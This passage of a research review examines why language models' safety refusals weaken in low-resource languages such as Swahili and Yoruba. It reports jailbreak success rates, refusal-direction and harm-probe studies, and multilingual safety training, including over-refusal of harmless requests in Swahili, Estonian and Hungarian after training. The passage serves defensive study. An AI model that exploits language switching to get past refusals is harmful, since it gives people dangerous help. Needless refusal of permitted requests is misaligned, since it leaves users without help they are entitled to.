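A reward gap of zero means that the model assigns both answers the same probability per token. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 1.58 in English, so the average token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as that of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the average token of the safe answer was only 1.05 times as probable.

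These are the results for 100 requests, translated by machine from English:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, reward gap | Llama, ASR | Gemma 2 9B, reward gap | Gemma, ASR | Qwen 2.5 7B, reward gap | Qwen, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
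| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

Within each model, languages with a larger reward gap almost always had a lower ASR. This held without exception for Gemma. For Qwen, there were two exceptions. English had both a larger reward gap and a higher ASR than Chinese, as did Swahili compared with Bengali.

The relationship between reward gap and attack success rate (ASR) doesn't hold across models. Qwen in English and Gemma in Korean had nearly the same ASR (13% and 14%), though Qwen's reward gap was four times as large. A developer therefore couldn't judge an upgrade by the reward gap alone.

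Qwen's 98% attack success rate in Swahili may also overstate how often it gives harmful help. In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal. If they used the same rule for this figure, the 98% includes irrelevant answers. Atil and colleagues counted only harmful answers as successes and found a rate of 17% for the same model in Swahili, though on different requests. The reward gap may reflect how readily a model refuses more than how much harmful help it gives.

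The reward gap and the ASR move together, which is not very surprising. Models tend to write answers they assign high probability, so the two numbers partly measure the same thing. The reward gap shows that the preference for safe answers is weak in Bengali, but it doesn't explain why. The Chinese results offer a hint, because Qwen's preference for safe answers was about five times as large as Llama's. Something in the developers' training caused that difference, but it could have been the safety data or the much larger share of Chinese in Qwen's pre-training text. Zhao and colleagues then trained models to widen the reward gap in other languages, using English as the target.

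### A refusal signal that is too weak

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them per token in Qwen2.5-7B. These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the text. Researchers record them for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

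refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

The result is called a direction because it shows which way the activations shift when a request is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that, in English, adding this direction to a model's activations made the model refuse even harmless requests, so the direction helps cause refusal.

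Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction calculated from English also works in other languages. They used 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages and counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered the attack success rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions calculated from German and Thai had similar effects, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Models therefore don't seem to learn a separate way of refusing in each language.

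Wang and colleagues concluded that safety training carries over less well to some languages because the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly in those languages. In English, the two kinds of request formed distinct clusters in the model's activations. In other languages the clusters were closer together, and the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse lay between them.

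Their own figures include an exception. On their scale, where a higher score means clearer separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet its attack success rate was 82.9% in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Clear separation by this measure is evidently not enough to make a model refuse.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B:

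| Language | ASR, counting all non-refusals | ASR after adding the English direction | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, perhaps because it is close to Russian. In Bashkir and Tajik, the English direction increased refusals but left more than 40% of the requests unrefused. The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. The model seems to have a shared refusal mechanism for languages in which it already refuses fairly often, but this mechanism seems to fade out in languages where it refuses less.

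### Does the model detect the harm at all?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and still not refused. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the second is more common. They tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped using the same Common Crawl cutoffs as Deng and colleagues. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

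The researchers calculated a harm direction from the high-resource languages and scored each request by how far its activations pointed along it. They then calculated AUC, which is how often a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

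In a further test, the researchers built a small classifier that detects harm from the models' activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Whenever it flagged a request, they strengthened the signal. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Such a small adjustment couldn't have worked so selectively unless the models' activations already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

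Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the harmless requests in that study were too easy. They were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a detector could succeed by picking up on style or alarming words. Balani and Panda trained detectors on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, once with easy harmless requests and once with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are some of the AUC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

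| Language | Easy harmless requests | Similar-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With the harder comparison, the detector was barely better than chance in Amharic. Results were similar for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B. Amharic had the worst translations, which probably explains some of its drop, but Telugu and Vietnamese had very different scores despite translations of about the same measured quality. The number of fragments a model splits each word into accounted for about half of the link with resource level, but nine languages are too few to say whether that splitting is a cause.

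*Minionese* helps reconcile the two results. It pairs each of its 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, which makes the comparison fairly hard. It also divides 18 languages into four tiers by amount of training text. Tier 3 contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and tier 4 contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. For plain translations, the attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 3.1 8B, counting every non-refusal as a success, rose from about 8% in tier 1 to over 70% in tiers 3 and 4.

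The internal measurements point to two kinds of failure. In tiers 1 to 3, detectors trained on each language separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85. Yet the models often failed to refuse harmful requests in tier 3, with an attack success rate of 96% for Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili. The paper's summary describes the refusal mechanism in low-resource languages as "intact but untriggered". In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the detectors' performance fell to near chance in the later layers, so those layers apparently no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

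Swahili did better in *Minionese* than in Balani and Panda's test, possibly because *Minionese* trained its detectors on Swahili activations, while Balani and Panda used English ones. A model might represent harm differently in Swahili than in English, so a refusal mechanism trained mostly in English might not be able to make full use of the Swahili representation. *Minionese* also measured the angle between the representations of harm in English and in other languages, where 0° means they coincide and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle was already 40–65° in tier 1 and reached 85–90° in tier 4.

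Safety training may not carry over fully even to languages a model knows well. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model built for English and the major Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the harm direction in English was very similar to those in five Indian languages (0.90, where 1 is identical), but the signal was weaker in the Indian languages (a strength of 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English).

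The model then used different components to produce the refusal in English and in the Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is divided into specialized parts called experts. The overlap between the experts that respond to harm in English and those that respond to it in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in a middle layer to 0.03 in the last one, about the level expected by chance. So a model can recognize harm in a similar way across languages and still refuse less reliably in some of them.

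The results from Aziz and colleagues suggest that this later step matters more in some models than in others. Among the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse after their adjustment, the classifier had flagged 67.8% as harmful. For Gemma the figure was only 6.3%, so nearly all of its remaining failures were requests the classifier had missed.

All of these measurements come from open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Outsiders can't record the activations of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so they can't tell whether those models have a stronger refusal signal in Swahili or reach the same result in another way.

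### Harms that English data doesn't cover

A shared refusal mechanism can only help if the model can identify something as dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Refusal training in English wouldn't prevent this if the model had never learned what the products were.

Results from safety classifiers suggest that local data improves them in ways translated data can't. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, a classifier trained on 386,000 examples adapted to the cultures of nine languages. It did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. The developers of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that adding data that was only translated made it worse.

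The general harm signal may still cover more local harms than one would expect. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian languages that are grounded in local culture. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, the best classifier for Gemma was right 90.2% of the time on IndoSafety and 93.3% on MultiJail's translated requests. The best reported figures for Llama were lower, at 71.3% and 76.5%, but the gap between the two sets was again small. Some of the Indonesian requests may describe harms that are recognizable anywhere, so this isn't a pure test of local knowledge.

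A model's poor grasp of a language can cause safety errors that look like missing cultural knowledge. Abdullahi and colleagues gave their models written safety rules in English, so the task didn't require knowledge of local norms. Even with the rules, the models misjudged 41% of the conversations in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo that they couldn't follow well, compared with 19% in Swahili.

Missing local knowledge also doesn't have to make a model less safe in one language than in another. In TukaBench, requests written by Africans raised the attack success rate most in English, so a Nigerian who asks about a local danger in English may be no safer than one who asks in Hausa.

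### What each explanation predicts about scaling

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what would narrow the gap:

| Explanation | A larger model | More multilingual text | More multilingual safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little safety data | Little effect | Little effect | Should narrow the gap |
| Too little text in pre-training | Helps if it learns more from the same text | Should help most | Little effect until the model knows the language |
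| Weaker preference for safe answers | Helps only if the English preference carries over better | May help indirectly | Should help, especially pairs of safe and unsafe answers |
| Refusal signal too weak | Helps if the signal grows faster than the ability to do harm | Should strengthen the signal | A small amount may be enough |
| Harms specific to a culture | Helps if it has learned more about local life | Helps if local people wrote the text | Helps if it covers local harms |

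Wang and colleagues and Ivanova used the same requests and judge on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5, so their results together provide a small test of size. When all non-refusals count as successful attacks, the attack success rate fell from 9.6% to 4.9% in English and from 74.0% to 61.5% in Yoruba. The gap shrank from 64.4 to 56.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the Yoruba rate to the English rate grew from 7.7 to 12.6, and the odds ratio grew from about 27 to 31. The larger model was somewhat safer in Yoruba but still far from safe, as one would expect if the main problem were a shortage of Yoruba text or safety data.

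The separation between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba didn't improve with model size. The score was 0.29 in the 7B model and 0.09 in the 14B model, although the larger model refused more often. The two studies may have measured the separation at different layers, so the drop could be misleading.

Apertus's results are harder to explain by a lack of understanding alone. The 70B version was less safe than the 8B version in languages such as Hungarian, although the larger model is unlikely to understand those languages less well. If its ability to give harmful help grew faster than its tendency to refuse, safety training in those languages would improve safety more than adding parameters.

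Researchers could separate these causes by running a few checks on two sizes of the same model. If a detector trained in the language can't distinguish harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones, the model probably needs more text in that language. If the detector succeeds but the model doesn't refuse, either the signal it detects is too weak or the later step that produces a refusal is failing. Researchers could find out which by strengthening the signal. Asking about the same local danger in English would show whether the model lacks knowledge of the danger or only fails to use it in the other language. Repeating the experiment by Shen and colleagues with safety data written by native speakers, in languages the model already understands well, would show how much of the gap comes from the safety data alone.

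## Does safety training in many languages close the gap, and what does it cost?

In several small open models, safety training in 44 languages cut the average attack success rate to 3% or less. The gap between languages nearly closed in percentage points but did not always shrink as a ratio. One model also began refusing many harmless requests in languages other than English, and all of the models got worse at mathematics, though the safety data may not be the cause. English-only safety training sometimes works almost as well in small models, but it seems to carry over less evenly to other languages in larger ones.

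### The argument for targeted training

The case for safety training aimed at more languages has three premises:

1. Larger and newer models still leave a gap between languages.
2. The gap comes from how developers train models, and greater capability alone won't remove it.
3. Safety training in more languages can remove the gap at a tolerable cost.

Shi and colleagues reach this conclusion from their Qwen results and call for safety training designed for particular languages. They didn't train any models, though, so their results can't show whether such training works.

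One objection is that upgrading a model and training it in more languages may not be separate options. An upgrade usually includes new safety training, and developers seldom disclose which languages it covers. Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no harmful answers in 60 languages, but Alibaba may have achieved this through targeted safety training in many languages. If so, the result supports such training and doesn't show that upgrades make it unnecessary.

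Undisclosed multilingual safety training is less likely in some older models. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 treat languages such as Bengali and Swahili as out of scope. An upgrade can also make a model safer in many languages without much safety data in them. This may have happened with Apertus 1.5, whose last training stage used only English prompts.

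Comparing released models can't settle the question. A better test is to take one model, add multilingual safety training and measure what changes.

### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues ran this test with MSafeTemp. They trained models on requests derived from 2,000 WildGuardMix prompts in 44 languages and kept all the HarmBench requests for testing.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The full training set had about 208,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 201,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. It also had 1.85 million general examples to preserve the model's other abilities, and these made up almost three quarters of the training signal. Llama and Olmo were trained on a sample of 400,000 examples in the same proportions.

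Some of the harmless requests were one-sentence tasks. Without them, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have led to a refusal, and a model might have learned to refuse any short request.

The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The researchers had each fine-tuned model answer the same request several times. If a model refused a harmful request in one attempt and answered it harmfully in another, they paired the two answers and marked the refusal as preferred. For harmless requests, they marked a helpful answer as preferred over a refusal.

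Most harmful requests produced no pair because the fine-tuned model never answered them harmfully. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, 53,184 came from harmless requests, so this stage mainly taught the model to stop refusing them.

These are the HarmBench results, with translated requests and English variants made in the same way:

| Model and stage | ASR in English | Average ASR, 60 languages | Gap in points | Over-refusal in English | Average over-refusal |
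|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 9.9% | 15.9% | 6.0 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.0 | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| After DPO as well | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 1.3% | 21.5% | 20.2 | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 4.3% | 2.8 | 10.3% | 28.4% |
| After DPO as well | 0.3% | 2.9% | 2.6 | 10.1% | 19.8% |
| Apertus 8B, original | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.8 | 20.8% | 10.3% |
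| After fine-tuning | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.6 | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| After DPO as well | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.5 | 6.2% | 6.3% |

The gap in percentage points shrank by at least two thirds in all three models. As a ratio, it fell from about 17 to 10 in Olmo and from 1.9 to 1.6 in Apertus, but it rose from 1.6 to 10 in Llama, which became much safer in other languages but improved proportionally more in English. The odds ratios moved in the same directions. Llama's new ratio is imprecise because its English rate is so low, but it would still be 4 if the English rate were at the top of its margin of error (0.5%).

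The same language model wrote the training and test requests, so the results could partly reflect the trained models' familiarity with its style. On MultiJail, which other researchers wrote, the training still lowered Llama's ASR from 4.3% to 1.7% in low-resource languages and from 1.4% to 0.4% in high-resource ones. The gap again narrowed, from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but the low-resource ASR rose from about 3 times the high-resource ASR to about 4 times.

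Two other judge models checked a sample of 5,000 answers from Llama and Apertus. By their labels, the attack success rate fell by 6.5 to 17.0 points, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 by the main judge's labels, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge.

Training also helped against jailbreak prompts, where the upgrade to Apertus 1.5 had done little. On localized requests with these prompts added, the ASR of the original Apertus 8B fell from 31.8% to 0.2%. The training data included requests with jailbreak prompts, so the drop may be smaller for prompts unlike those in the data.

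### More refusals outside English

After training, Olmo's over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8% on average but stayed at about 10% in English, so testing only in English would not have revealed the increase. The model refused 45.1% of the harmless requests in Swahili, 43.6% in Estonian and 38.9% in Hungarian, where it had previously refused fewer than 1%. Swahili speakers were much better protected, as the ASR fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but the model became much less useful to them.

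Other models fared better. After both stages, Llama's average over-refusal was only slightly higher than before, and Apertus's was lower. Apertus 1.5 8B had been very cautious, but its over-refusal fell from 23.2% to 6.0%, and its average ASR also fell, from 2.3% to 1.3%. The training seems to have made cautious models less cautious and permissive models more cautious.

Some of the measured over-refusal may be mild. In the sample from Llama and Apertus, most of the increase after fine-tuning disappeared when the researchers counted only full refusals, so many of the added refusals were only partial or hedged answers. They didn't include Olmo in this check.

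### Worse results in mathematics

The models also lost some general ability. These are scores before and after both stages of training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Model | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 63.6% | 84.0% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.1% | 62.3% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
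| Apertus 8B | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 70.2% | 64.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |

A drop of 15.5 points in Llama's maths score would be a serious loss for most developers. But the general examples may have caused it, rather than the safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that those examples weren't good enough. The examples may have replaced some of what the models had learned from their developers' own training.

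Another set of runs supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models that had only been pre-trained, with and without the general examples. The maths score of Apertus 1.5 fell from 67.6% to 58.0% with the full mix but only to 66.8% with the safety data alone. Olmo's score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% with the safety data alone, and Llama's hardly changed. The original Apertus was an exception, losing about five points with or without the general examples.

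This evidence is indirect, because a model straight from pre-training can score higher just by learning how to answer questions, which could hide a loss. Llama's score also fell from 56.3% after fine-tuning on the safety data alone to 49.2% after DPO. Training the finished models on the general examples alone would show more clearly how much of the loss comes from the safety data.

### Languages left out of training

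The HarmBench test includes 16 languages that weren't in the training data. They improved almost as much as the others:

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Untrained languages, before | Untrained languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

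A developer may therefore not need safety data in every language. But many of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data. For example, Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is similar to Portuguese.

Safety training lowered Apertus's ASR much less in Hausa and Zulu, the two untrained African languages, than in the three African languages in the training data. The ASR fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, compared with 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic, 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. Without Hausa and Zulu, the average ASR for untrained languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained ones.

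The ASR did fall in Hausa on localized requests, from 17.0% to zero. Llama's ASR in Zulu also fell, from 26.9% to 6.4%, although Zulu was its least safe language after training. So training can carry over to less related languages, but less reliably.

Including a language in the training data doesn't always make a model safer in that language either. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, the only increase in any language for these three models. The original Olmo may have been too weak in Amharic to give harmful help, and training in the language could have improved its fluency more than its safety.

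### Would English alone have been enough?

All the MSafeTemp runs used the full set of languages, so they can't show how much English safety data alone would have achieved. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares English-only with multilingual safety training using RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer.

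The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with different sets of languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. These are the average attack success rates on 1,400 test requests per language:

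| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own version | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| With refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| In the six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| In all languages except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
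| In all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In the 70B model, the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between low-resource and high-resource languages was 7.9 points after English-only safety training and 0.6 points after safety training in all 12 languages. The ratio between the two groups' ASRs also fell, from 7.7 to 4.5. Slovenian improved most, with its ASR falling from 19.8% to 1.5%.

The 8B model showed the reverse, with a gap of 1.5 points after English-only training and 4.9 points after training in all 12 languages. The paper describes the 12-language set as the best for both sizes, but in its own results that set gave the 8B model the highest average ASR of the four sets.

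Part of the reason may be that English-only training changed which language the 8B model answered in. The share of answers in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, but it isn't much help to someone who can't read it. The 70B model nearly always answered in the user's language.

The English-only set also had far fewer examples than the 12-language set (2,889 versus 34,668), so some of the 70B model's improvement could come from having more examples, whatever their language. An English set of 34,668 examples would be a fairer comparison.

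Meta's own versions also provide a clean test of scaling. From 8B to 70B, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages fell from 16.5 to 2.8 points, and the ratio fell from about 9 to 3. This supports the finding by Atil and colleagues that the larger Llama 3.1 has a smaller gap. Retraining in all 12 languages reduced the gap further.

### Do related languages help each other?

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. They conclude that safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. For example, training in Slovak alone left an attack success rate of 4.6% in Czech but 17.6% in English.

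But the amount of text available in the training language seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related. English-only training gave lower attack success rates in Polish, Czech, Portuguese and Spanish than training in a related language did. The attack success rate in Spanish was 12.4% after training in Italian and 3.4% after training in German, although Italian is much closer to Spanish.

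Training in Latvian alone worked worst, with an average attack success rate of about 21% across the 12 languages. Even in Latvian, the rate was 8.1% after this training, compared with 6.2% after English-only training. A few thousand examples in a language that a small model knows poorly may therefore be less useful than the same number in English. Shen and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on single low-resource languages.

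Neuwinger and colleagues later used MultiJail to test a public version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on RefusEU. The model gave no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, even though its safety data covered only European languages. General caution may explain some of this, because RefusEU has no examples that teach the model to answer harmless requests, only examples that teach it to refuse.

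### Matching the preference for safe answers in English

Good safety data is scarce in many languages, so some researchers have tried to make better use of what a model already learned in English. MPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed, tries to make a model's preference for safe answers (its reward gap) as strong in other languages as it is in English. Training minimizes this quantity:

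loss = (β × reward gap in the other language − reward gap in English)² + (change in the model's English activations)²

The English reward gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the target stays fixed. The constant β sets the scale. With Llama's reward gaps of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and a β of 1, the first part of the loss starts at about 2.3 and falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58. The second part penalizes changes to how the model represents English requests, to protect its existing abilities.

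Ordinary DPO trains a model to favor safe answers over unsafe ones, without a target taken from English. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lack of an English target makes it more sensitive to bad translations. They trained with each method on the same 100 requests in seven languages, using machine translation for all but English.

On MultiJail, MPO lowered Llama's average ASR across six languages from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO lowered it to 14.7%. The difference was particularly large in Swahili, where MPO lowered the rate from 37.8% to 10.8% and DPO lowered it only to 37.1%. With MPO, the gap between the English rate and the average for Bengali and Swahili shrank from 29.1 to 9.4 points, but the ratio of that average to the English rate rose from 3.0 to 5.2. Llama's maths score stayed at 88% in English and rose from 40.1% to 44.7% in the other languages, so MPO avoided the drawback seen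 with MSafeTemp.

A later test was less favourable. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the public MPO version of Llama on MultiJail and found an average ASR of 3.9% outside English, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The difference could be due to chance, but the test showed no sign of improvement.

Zhao and colleagues' ASR counts deflections as well as harmful answers, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted only harmful answers. MPO may therefore have turned many deflections into refusals without making harmful answers much rarer. That would still be useful, because a model that deflects only because it misunderstands a request may not keep doing so.

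### Training with translated requests only

MPO needs safe and unsafe answers in every language it targets. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses answers only in English and needs only translated requests for the other languages.

They add a second goal to ordinary English safety training, which is to make the model represent a request in the same way whatever its language. For each request, they record the model's activations in ten languages and convert each set of activations into a vector of length 1. They then calculate the singular values of the matrix made up of these vectors. Singular values measure how strongly the vectors spread in different directions. If all the vectors point the same way, only the largest value, σ₁, is above zero. The extra loss for one request is:

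consistency loss = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

The sum covers all the singular values, and τ controls how sharply the loss favours the largest one. If two languages have vectors at right angles, both singular values are 1, and the loss is 0.69 when τ is 1. If the vectors point the same way, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.22 for the same τ.

If this works, a model that has learned to refuse a request in English should also refuse it in Swahili, because it represents the two requests in almost the same way. That addresses a weakness that *Minionese* found in models, whose representations of harm in English and in low-resource languages had little in common.

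Bu and colleagues used 2,835 training examples. These are some of their results on MultiJail:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Qwen, English-only DPO | Qwen, with consistency loss | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma, English-only DPO | Gemma, with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 33.0% | 17.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
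| Swahili | 30.8% | 25.1% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Javanese (not in training) | 10.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

When trained with the consistency loss, each model gave at most three harmful answers to the 315 requests in any language, so almost no gap between languages remained by any measure.

The gain seems to come from better refusals, not just more deflections. On a second test, the share of Qwen's Swahili answers that the judge rated safe rose from 6.1% to 92.8%. Bu and colleagues also trained Qwen with MPO on their own data. That model's attack success rate in Swahili was only 0.3% on MultiJail, but 4.4% of its Swahili answers on the second test were rated safe, so many of its answers were probably neither harmful nor proper refusals.

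The method used about 1.8 million tokens of training text, compared with roughly 15 million for MPO. It had little effect on general knowledge in English. In other languages, the average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7% for Qwen and rose from 49.3% to 54.6% for Gemma. These tests don't measure over-refusal, which was Olmo's main problem after MSafeTemp training.

### English-only training and model size

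Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. This table shows the average share of answers rated safe in their five low-resource languages, which were Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish:

| Model size | Original | English-only DPO | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15.6% | 37.3% | 93.0% |
| 3B | 16.1% | 30.1% | 88.9% |
| 7B | 25.3% | 35.1% | 93.8% |

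The original 7B model was the safest of the three, but it gained the least from English-only training. Its share of safe responses rose by about 10 points, compared with 14 for the 3B model and 22 for the 1.5B model. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models rely more on representations shared between languages, while larger ones have room for separate ones for each language.

The RefusEU results fit this explanation, since English-only training worked worse in low-resource languages for the 70B model than for the 8B one. The pattern has been seen in only two model families, though, and both experiments used small amounts of safety data. If it holds in other families, developers of larger models will have more reason to include other languages in safety training.

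### Protective prompts

Adding protective instructions when someone uses the model is much cheaper because it requires no training. Shi and colleagues tested three such methods on Lingua-SafetyBench. The most effective was self-examination, in which the model checks its answer for harmful content and replaces it with a refusal if it finds any.

With Google's Gemini-3, self-examination lowered the ASR from 19.67% to 16.67% in English and Chinese and from 25.33% to 19.71% in the other eight languages. The gap fell from 5.7 to 3.0 points, and the ratio from 1.29 to 1.18. The sample was small, so chance could explain the narrowing. Even if the narrowing is real, the model still gave about four-fifths as many harmful answers in the other eight languages as it did without self-examination.

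Another method asked the model to think in English before answering in the user's language, but this helped only slightly. The third, a short instruction that had worked as a defence in earlier research, made nearly every model less safe. In Qwen3-VL, it raised the ASR by 73.5% in English and Chinese and by 52.4% in the other languages. These relative increases would take the average rates from about 25% to 43% and from 33% to 50%. The gap between the two groups would shrink, but only because the ASR would rise more in English and Chinese. Shi and colleagues suggest that the instruction strengthened the model's tendency to do what users asked, even when the request was harmful.
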